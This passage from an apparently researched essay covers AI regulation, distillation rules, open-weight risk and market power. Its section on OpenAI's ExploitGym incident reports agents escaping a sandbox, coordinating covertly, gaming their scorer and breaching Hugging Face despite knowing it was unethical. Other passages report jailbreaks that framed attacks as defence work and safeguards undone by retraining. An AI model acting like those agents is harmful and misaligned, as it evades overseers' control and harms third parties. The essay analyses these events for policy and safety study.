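| Evaluators | Government standards, perhaps licences and ratings | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves |
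| When the government may act | A significant risk of catastrophe remains despite safeguards, or the company has not had a proper evaluation | The risk is foreseeable and imminent, and involves more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| How it may block a model | Several options, one of which is to go through the courts | Only by persuading a federal court, which gives no special weight to the department's or the evaluators' views |
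| Changing the rules later | An agency reviews at least yearly which developers are covered | The department may not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |

The draft would have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and the New York and Illinois laws. Amodei had said in June that Anthropic helped pass those two. The draft also covered state rules on outside evaluation, so it would presumably have overridden the Massachusetts proposal, which Anthropic had praised two months earlier. Calvin, the critic from Encode, thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model.

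Frontier developers would still have had to pay for evaluations, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Cheap audits would have saved developers money, but the public would have been worse off if an audit missed something. None of the critics Hashim quoted complained that the draft was too hard on startups.

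This makes the draft poor evidence that Anthropic wants to shut out rivals. The draft would have helped OpenAI and Google as well. A large company that wanted to raise rivals' costs might prefer to leave different state laws in place, because it could afford lawyers in every state and a smaller company couldn't. The draft fits much better with Stigler's broader claim that an industry seeks a regulator it finds acceptable.

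But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill in Congress, in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Like the draft, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws. An early version limited this to three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's override language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. By November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further, as his second pacing essay showed.

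### The money in distillation rules

Of the measures Amodei asked for in July, a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, best fits the charge of regulatory capture. In its June framework, Anthropic asks large developers to monitor for "unauthorized distillation attacks" and wants channels for reporting them to the government and to one another. Monitoring costs these developers money, but they would probably do it anyway to protect their models. If the reports led to enforcement, it would mainly hurt those who had been distilling the models, including Chinese developers that sell cheaper competing models.

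A startup or university that falls below the revenue thresholds for safety testing and reporting to the government could still be accused of distillation. The leading companies might also all refuse to serve anyone on a shared list of suspects.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a closed model earns its developer $20 billion a year more than it costs to run, and that a distilled copy would force the price down until almost all of that was gone. Each month the rule delayed the copy would be worth about $1.7 billion to the developer, more than three hundred times the $5 million compliance cost in the earlier example. A purely commercial company would gladly accept years of safety testing in exchange for such a rule.

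Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that a distilled model may copy a strong model's ability to hack without its safeguards, and that the copy's developer may then publish the weights. This argument is good for hacking and biology but weak for a copy that summarises contracts, though contract work may be worth more to Anthropic. A rule aimed at safety could cover only dangerous abilities, or only people who use fake accounts to get around a ban. A rule against "unauthorized" distillation is much broader, because each company decides in its terms of service what it authorises. Anthropic's call for stronger curbs and Meta's call for looser ones each suit the company making them.

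### Public statements, lobbying and election money

OpenAI's lobbying appears to conflict with its public statements. In November, its leaders asked for rules that would bind every laboratory, but in August its lobbyists had opposed a rule that would have bound every large laboratory selling in Massachusetts. OpenAI says it wants independent assessments handled at the federal level. That position is consistent, and it places little burden on the company while Congress hasn't acted.

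The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's federal proposal specified the override of state law in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. If Congress enacted the override first, companies would be free of the state rules before the federal ones worked.

The companies and their leaders have also put money into elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against what its backers consider excessive AI regulation. Brockman gave as an individual. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial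 backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals.

This spending suggests that strict rules don't protect the leading companies, since the president of OpenAI would otherwise have little reason to help fund a campaign against them. Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders may still each want rules that suit their own company. Anthropic's $20 million gift is about a tenth of a day's revenue at the company's present size, so it can't prove much about sincerity either way.

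### Asking for a veto over one's own products

In June, Amodei proposed giving officials the power to block releases. Anthropic's best reply to the charge that it wants rules to protect it from rivals is that officials could use this power against Anthropic itself. The argument is that a company seeking only protection would not propose this.

Other details of the framework support this reply:

- Fines would rise with a company's global revenue, so the largest companies would pay the most.
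- Obeying the federal rules would give a company no immunity from lawsuits, which is the favour that Huang suspects the industry of wanting.
- The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below SB 53's line, so the lower one would catch more of Anthropic's own models.
- Developers would be exempt unless they earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. In 2025, Anthropic had suggested a revenue line of about $100 million for its transparency rules, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, so it now wants to spare more companies.

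But companies in licensed industries routinely accept such vetoes. The board in Stigler's example could refuse an established airline a new route, but the airlines still benefited because it also refused newcomers. A drug company may have a product rejected by the regulator and still be glad that a small competitor can't afford the trials. Accepting a veto suggests that a company expects to pass the test, and it could still want protection from rivals.

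The government had also shown that it could stop Anthropic without a new law. An order in June covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos for all customers to make sure it complied (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). A law that requires officials to convince a judge first might therefore give a company more freedom than it had before. Hashim thinks the leaked draft came from a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. That fear is understandable, but accepting a blocking power that is so hard to use is not much of a sacrifice. The reply therefore works for the June framework and mostly fails for the October draft.

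The framework could still favour closed companies over open ones. It would let the government act when a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Open developers can't rely on filters, so however much they spend on compliance, their model may fail where an identical closed model would pass.

The framework's thresholds would exempt some of these open rivals. A laboratory that gave away a frontier model would have no obligations under the framework if it earned less than $500 million from AI and spent less than $1 billion on research. A company determined to suppress open models would be unlikely to leave that gap. Amodei's July request that every sufficiently capable model be tested would close the gap and give established developers of closed models a real advantage over developers of open ones. Whether that advantage is unfair depends on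 whether publishing a model's weights makes it more dangerous.

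## Whether published weights make harm more or less likely

The signatories of the open-weights letter expect openness to help defenders, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. Laboratory experiments, government tests and one very large break-in now give some evidence about who is right, and the answer looks different for hacking than for biological weapons.

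### Marginal risk

A criminal can already search the web, use free hacking tools or try to fool a closed model. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to all that. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating it:

1. Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
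3. List the defences that exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two examples themselves, and judged the marginal risk to be larger for fake sexual images of real people. People were using open image models to make vast numbers of these images, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, since attackers had long had automatic tools for this and defenders could use the new models too.

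Models have become far more capable since then, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what was already available.

Anyone who says that releasing an open model adds no new risk has to know how well closed models' safeguards work, as well as what those models can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals a month ask a closed model for help with an attack, and its safeguards stop 900 of them. If somebody then publishes an equally capable open model, a comparison of abilities alone would show no marginal risk, but up to 900 more criminals a month could get help. If the safeguards had stopped only 300, the open model could add at most 300.

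### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, fix every copy or recall it. A company that hosts the model could watch for abuse, but it may not. For example, users can avoid the filter on Moonshot's own K3 service by switching to another host. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 both on that service and on another company's machines, which ran the official weights without a filter.

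Two events in the summer of 2026 show why it matters that a company can withdraw a model. In June, Anthropic was able to switch off Fable and Mythos when the government blocked them. According to Forlini, the government was responding to reports that someone had got around Fable's safeguards on hacking. In July, after a research model attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all use of the model and locked away its weights.

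Closed developers don't always use these powers in time. Soni and Singh wrote for Reuters that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating an attack as legitimate defence work. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an entry on an unofficial wiki, describes one operator who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The firm Gambit Security disclosed that campaign after recovering the attacker's materials. The same entry mentions an earlier campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, that used the company's Claude Code against about 30 targets. The safeguards failed both times, but in the earlier case the developer could at least warn people. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have been able to notice.

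### A hacking case

A criminal gang might want an open model to do most of the work of breaking into a small company's network. Such gangs already exist and have other tools. Forlini reported that the security company Sysdig had documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in July. The small company's defences are the usual ones, such as updating its software and watching for intruders.

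The best evidence of what an open model adds comes from the British and American government institutes that test AI, which examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test that used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far a model could get towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable at hacking, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

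The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

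The closed models scored higher partly because the institutes had switched off the models' safeguards. A gang using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards first, so K3 probably adds some risk for small companies even though stronger closed models exist. But a company can also use K3 to look for security holes in its own network and close many of them by installing updates. The simulation also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it may exaggerate what K3 could do to a company that watches for attacks.

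In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers had. This assumption matters more now, and it holds only if closed models stay ahead and defenders are allowed to use them for security work.

### A biological case

In the biological case, the worry is a novice with little laboratory training who wants to make a known disease agent. Much of the relevant information is already public. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies which found that language models didn't significantly improve access to it compared with the internet alone. They added that information may not be the main obstacle. The novice also needs materials and practical skill, so a model becomes dangerous when it can supply some of that skill, for instance by explaining why an experiment failed.

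OpenAI tested for this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what a determined attacker could turn the model into, whereas other developers had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on compute, who still couldn't train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they produced a version that refused almost nothing and was otherwise as capable as before. They then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology, and did the same for hacking.

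They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the others. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Training on hacking made little difference, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

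According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level. A sceptic might discount this because OpenAI wanted to release the model, but the researchers explained where their estimate could be wrong. They had not retrained the rival open models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. But a real attacker might have better data and tools than they used.

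Wallace and colleagues' most important warning was that many small increases in risk can add up. Suppose open models score 30 on a test of biological skill, and a score of 60 would be dangerous. If each new release scores 3 points more than the last, the tenth will reach 60, even though none of the ten added much marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues therefore wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. OpenAI had already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High for biology in July 2025. The joint British and American assessment of K3 covered only hacking, so it does not show whether K3 has reached that level.

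Defending against a pandemic would also take years, as Amodei argued, so a small increase in the chance of one could easily matter more than a large increase in the number of hacked networks.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Most safeguards train a model not to use dangerous material it has learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone with the weights can undo this, usually within a few hundred steps of further training. They instead tried to keep the model from learning the material.

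Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents, and filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

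The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination held up when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a person who can find the right document could also just read it, so the model would add less. They acknowledged that 10,000 retraining steps is not much for a determined attacker, but thought good training material might be harder to get, since a fairly harmless research version had cost more than $200,000.

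OpenAI's experience suggests that lightly filtering a model's training data isn't enough to limit its biological skill. The company had roughly halved some of the biological data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no clear effect.

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who work on vaccines. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible solution, and Amodei called this research promising in his post for Anthropic. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic added a small separate module to a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, most of what it learns goes into the virology module. The developer can later delete that module and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

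The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. With the module for one of these subjects deleted, the model did almost as badly on that subject as one that had never seen the material, and malicious retraining didn't restore much of the skill. The method worked on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A developer could in principle publish a model without its virology module and let vetted laboratories use the complete one.

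Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and don't yet know how best to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic hasn't used the work in its products. Larger models remained better at the deleted subject than small ones, even though they lost more relative to an untouched model of the same size. K3 has roughly three trillion parameters, about 600 times as many as the largest model they tested.

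Both methods seem better suited to biology than to hacking. Most users don't need a model with detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but repairing software requires knowledge of how it breaks. If the methods work on full-size models, they could make it reasonable to publish some models whose biological risks would otherwise be too high.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, asks AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that its customers' models have, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agent off the internet and away from the other agents. The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal server, and this turned out to be the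 way out. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- May: During training, agents began leaving notes for one another on the package server, some of them while stuck on tasks they couldn't do without outside files. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time.
- 26 June to 7 July: Agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the server. An alert on 27 June led staff to investigate, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.
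- 8 and 9 July: Agents found a new way to exchange messages, and broke out to the internet through another flaw that nobody had known about.
- 10 to 13 July: Agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. They used these, together with weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes datasets, to get into its systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.
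- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose model was behind it.
- 19 to 21 July: An alert about OpenAI's own network led the company to investigate. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public the next day.

An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

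OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they went ahead to help the group cheat.

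Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact anything that wasn't public. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it.

The agents did less damage than their access allowed. Hugging Face's timeline reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions (quoted at length in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. OpenAI's report adds that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that whenever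 the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a mode that only simulates the result.

The attack is good evidence that keeping weights private doesn't prevent loss of control. OpenAI had several warnings, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. But OpenAI could shut the research model down once it understood what had happened. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, says K3 also got out of a British test environment through a configuration mistake. It reports no direct harm. If a downloaded copy of K3 did something worse, only the people running it could stop it.

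### What the defenders needed

Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, after closed American models refused to analyse the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had already flagged the break-in. GLM-5.2 then helped to reconstruct it in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's machines, the team could analyse the logs without sending the stolen credentials in them outside the company.

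David Sacks took the episode as proof that safeguards weaken American defence. "There's no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle", he wrote. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the traces of the break-in, although it is well behind the best closed models at hacking. Reading those traces seems to take less skill than carrying out a break-in. The episode therefore strongly supports making models like GLM-5.2 freely available, but only weakly supports publishing the most capable models. The open-weights letter says defenders need capabilities comparable to the attackers', but the defenders in this case didn't need them. Defenders might need them for other work,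 such as finding a flaw before anyone has exploited it.

OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams, but only after the attack was over (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face also had experts and powerful computers at hand, which most victims lack.

One case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. To know whether open models help attackers or defenders more, we would have to count the attacks they enabled and the attacks they helped stop. Attackers rarely announce which model they used, and companies have little reason to publicise failed attacks.

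There are general reasons to expect either result. Attackers need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to worry about all of them. But defenders can take their time examining their own systems and can share their fixes. More capable models probably help organisations that update quickly and hurt those that don't.

### What outsiders learn from open models

Publishing weights might also reduce harm indirectly, by helping outsiders make AI safer. Kapoor and colleagues argued that researchers need the weights for several kinds of work on safety and on how models work internally. Closed developers regularly retire old models, so researchers cannot repeat experiments on them, and the developers' filters can block studies of harmful behaviour.

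For example, the government institutes could run only some of their hacking tests on K3 while Moonshot was hosting it. Two weeks after the weights came out, Agarwal published an audit of the model's honesty, persuasion, misalignment and other subjects. Agarwal didn't need Moonshot's permission to run the downloaded version.

Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot about closed models too. Wijk and colleagues saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the July attack. But OpenAI decided whether to give them access, and the public first heard about the attack from its victim.

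It is hard to say how much harm this research prevents. It helps most if discoveries about open models also apply to the stronger closed ones, and they may not. Much of the research doesn't need a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, learned something useful about safeguards from models far smaller than K3, and published those models for others to study. So the research argument, like the Hugging Face episode, mostly supports publishing models that are some way behind the best.

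### How many months defenders have

If open models trail closed ones, defenders have some time to prepare before everyone can use a new ability. Studies from 2024 put the lag at six to twelve months, but the field has changed too much since then for that figure to be reliable, and the lag varies by skill. Forlini reported that Business Insider had described GLM-5.2 as on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Yet in July K3, which is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, was still far behind the best American models in that skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if K3 was trained on the outputs of closed models that refuse to demonstrate serious hacking.

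In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, which gives a rough figure for the lag in that one skill. The statement came about eight months after the company began holding Mythos back, six months after a coalition of large companies got it and four months after the wider release. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it has an interest in how close Chinese models appear to be because it is asking for tighter chip controls.

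Six months is enough to repair a lot of software, and the coalition's members could use Mythos to do it. A hospital outside the coalition had less time, and may not have installed the repairs. Six months would allow much less preparation in biology, where it means stockpiling equipment, developing vaccines and watching for outbreaks.

The lead would disappear if a developer published a model as good as the best closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends testing open models more heavily the closer they are to the closed frontier, with outside audits and the most intensive testing for those that overtake it. This makes good sense for hacking, but relying on it for biology would be a mistake, because a model far behind the frontier could still help a novice make a weapon.

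### Which models and which harms

For most models and most uses, publishing the weights probably adds little risk. The main exception is fake sexual images, though holding back new models would do little to stop people from making them with models they already have.

Open models with K3's hacking skill probably lead to more attacks on small and badly defended organisations, but they also give defenders a tool that nobody can withhold in an emergency. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. The case for delaying publication is much stronger for a model that can turn half of a set of browser flaws into full control of a computer. Gold's law would require publishing such a model on launch day, which would give it to attackers at the same time as the people who have to fix the software. Publication might be reasonable several months later, after those people have had time to fix it.

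In biology, a model that is a few months behind the frontier is not much safer. Publishing a model adds little risk as long as it gives novices no meaningful help. If it could give them such help, even if only after someone retrains it, the developer should keep the weights private unless it can permanently remove the dangerous knowledge. Nobody has yet shown how to do this in a model the size of K3.

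The evidence on loss of control is the thinnest. Developers who keep their weights private can lose control of their models too, but they can turn them off afterwards. This ability becomes more valuable as models get better at spreading and hiding. For weaker models, the research benefit of publishing weights may well outweigh the loss of an off switch.

It is therefore fair for biology testing rules to be harder for open developers to pass, and the limit there should stay fixed however good the closed models become. For hacking, the limit could rise as defenders catch up.

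## Whether published weights spread power

Zuckerberg and Huang defend open weights partly as a way to stop a few companies from controlling AI. Whether open weights would do this is a separate question from whether they help hackers or cause other harm. The answer depends largely on which kind of control they mean, because a company needs far more than weights to build a frontier model, sell it and stay ahead.

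### The layers of control

| Layer | Who controls it | What changes when a developer publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia above all, a few manufacturers, and governments that license exports | Nothing directly, though demand for chips may rise |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller clouds | More of them can offer the same model |
| Money for training | Investors, rich parent companies and some states | The developer may find it harder to earn the money back |
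| Weights | The developer | Anyone can keep, run and alter a copy |
| Training data | The developer and the firms that sell it data | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the data too |
| Distribution | Companies that already have many millions of users | New products cost less to build, but still have to find users |
| Unreleased models | The developer's leaders and some of its staff | Nothing |

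A hospital that downloads a model no longer depends on the developer to keep it running. But it still has to buy or rent chips, and if it rents them from Microsoft, it depends on Microsoft. Depending on a cloud provider is often an improvement, because several clouds can run the same weights and the hospital can move if one raises its price. Changing clouds helps less with a closed model like Claude, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell, because Anthropic still decides how it behaves and when to retire it.

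### Why openness may leave power where it is

The best-known argument that open AI changes little is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published in Nature in 2024. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and West helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies. They examined what goes into an AI system, including data, human labour, software tools and compute, and asked how much of it outsiders get when a company calls a model open.

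They agreed that the most open models let people study, reuse and build on them, but didn't think this alone would reduce the largest companies' power over AI. Few outsiders can afford the compute and data to build the next model, and those who adapt an existing one often have to run it on a big company's cloud.

The companies can also profit from openness. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, which are free tools for building models. People who learn these tools produce work that fits easily into Meta's or Google's systems, and neither company has to pay the many outsiders who improve the tools. Widder, Whittaker and West also warned that powerful companies use claims about openness to shape policy. The July letter fits that warning fairly well, since some of its main signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models need.

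Kimi K3 is evidence both for and against their argument. It came from a startup rather than one of the large companies they had in mind, and it came close to the best closed models of the time. But publishing the weights gave Moonshot no more compute, and the company had already had to turn away new subscribers because it didn't have enough.

### Prices, switching and entry

The best reply comes from ordinary price theory. A company can have most of the customers in a market and still have little power over them if they can easily leave. With an open model available, the most that a closed developer can charge a customer is roughly:

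highest price = cost of using the open model + extra value of the closed model + cost of switching

Suppose a law firm would pay up to $300,000 a year to have AI review its documents. If only one closed model could do the work, its developer could charge nearly all of that. Now suppose an open model can do it for $40,000, the closed model's better work is worth another $25,000 to the firm, and switching would cost $15,000 in the first year. The closed model's developer can then charge at most $80,000, so the firm saves money even if it never switches. If the open model improves until the closed one is worth only $5,000 more, the limit falls to $60,000.

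K3 was good enough to put this kind of pressure on the leaders. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models Elo ratings for professional work. According to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, K3 scored 1,686 in July and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 1,747. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means K3's work would win about 41% of direct comparisons. Many customers could bargain with an alternative that close, though OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then.

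Published weights also make it cheaper for new companies to enter the market. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote in March that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, according to the consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026). Anysphere therefore avoided about a quarter of the compute bill and the experiments Moonshot had needed to make the base work. It still had to pay for the other three quarters, so a well-funded startup could do the same, but not everybody could.

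Even politicians who want American companies to use fewer Chinese models accept part of this reply. In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, two committee chairmen recognised that open models offer "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

Anthropic's results suggest the pressure has limits. Its revenue grew more than twelvefold in a year when customers could download better and better open models for free. Demand for AI was growing so fast that open and closed models could both gain, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have charged without open competitors. But many customers evidently thought its models were worth the extra money.

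Widder, Whittaker and West could accept the price argument without giving up their own. A law firm that pays $60,000 instead of $300,000 is much better off, but it gains no say in what the next frontier model will be able to do or who gets to use it first.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all of them would fill about 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because every group of 32 parameters needs a scaling factor. Moonshot also keeps some parts of the model, such as the attention layers and the image encoder, at higher precision, according to the technical summary in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

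K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4%, for any one token. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks called experts, and 16 of them process each token. This greatly reduces the calculation needed but doesn't reduce the memory much, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be ready.

Models run on specialised chips called accelerators. One of these, Nvidia's B300, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could just hold K3's weights. A server with eight has about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on, and Dell lists one of its B300 servers as compatible with K3. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators because a larger group can serve many users more efficiently.

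Prices vary a lot, so the costs below are based on assumed prices of $50,000 to buy an accelerator with its share of the server and $5 an hour to rent one.

| Task | Accelerators | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run K3 for a small organisation | 8 | $400,000 to buy, or $350,000 a year to rent |
| Run K3 for many customers | 64 | $3.2 million to buy, or $2.8 million a year to rent |
| Adapt K3 by training a small add-on for a week | 16 | $13,000 in rent |
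| Retrain all of K3's parameters for a week | 256 | $215,000 in rent |
| Train a similar model from scratch | 2,400 for three months | $26 million in rent for the final run |

Retraining every parameter takes far more memory than running the model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store its value, the latest correction and a record of earlier corrections. That comes to 45 terabytes, which would fill 156 accelerators and leave no memory for the computation itself. Training an add-on takes much less memory because the published parameters stay fixed and the computer adjusts only a small extra set.

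The last row uses the standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Assuming 30 trillion tokens, about twice what Moonshot used for K2, this gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The row also assumes that each accelerator manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The real bill would be much larger because it would also include failed experiments, data, salaries and the later training in which the model practises tasks.

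A university laboratory could spend about $2,000 to rent a server and experiment with K3 for a weekend. A large hospital could afford to run its own copy if it could also hire people to maintain it. A well-funded startup could retrain all of K3, but only a rich company or a state could build the next K3.

Most people who use K3 will never run it themselves. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so someone who needs a million a day would pay about $5,500 a year, compared with $350,000 to rent a server. These customers benefit from published weights mainly because rival hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

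Moonshot's licence limits that competition. Willison (2026) noted that the K3 licence is no longer labelled a modified MIT licence, although some reports had described it as one, and that it goes further than K2's rule about displaying the model's name. A company that sells K3 as a cloud service and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore ask the large hosts for a share of the money, the kind of royalty that would weaken Gold's proposed law.

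Databricks, a data company that hosts Moonshot's models, also forbids customers to use the models or their output to develop products that compete with the models. A startup that rented a Kimi model there to train a rival coding model would probably break those terms. The licence and the hosting terms make K3 less useful for competing with Moonshot than for competing with Anthropic.

### How widely companies use open models

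The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on 20 November about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen had spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones.

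Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, by the House chairmen's count, Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. In the latest independent ranking the chairmen looked at, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

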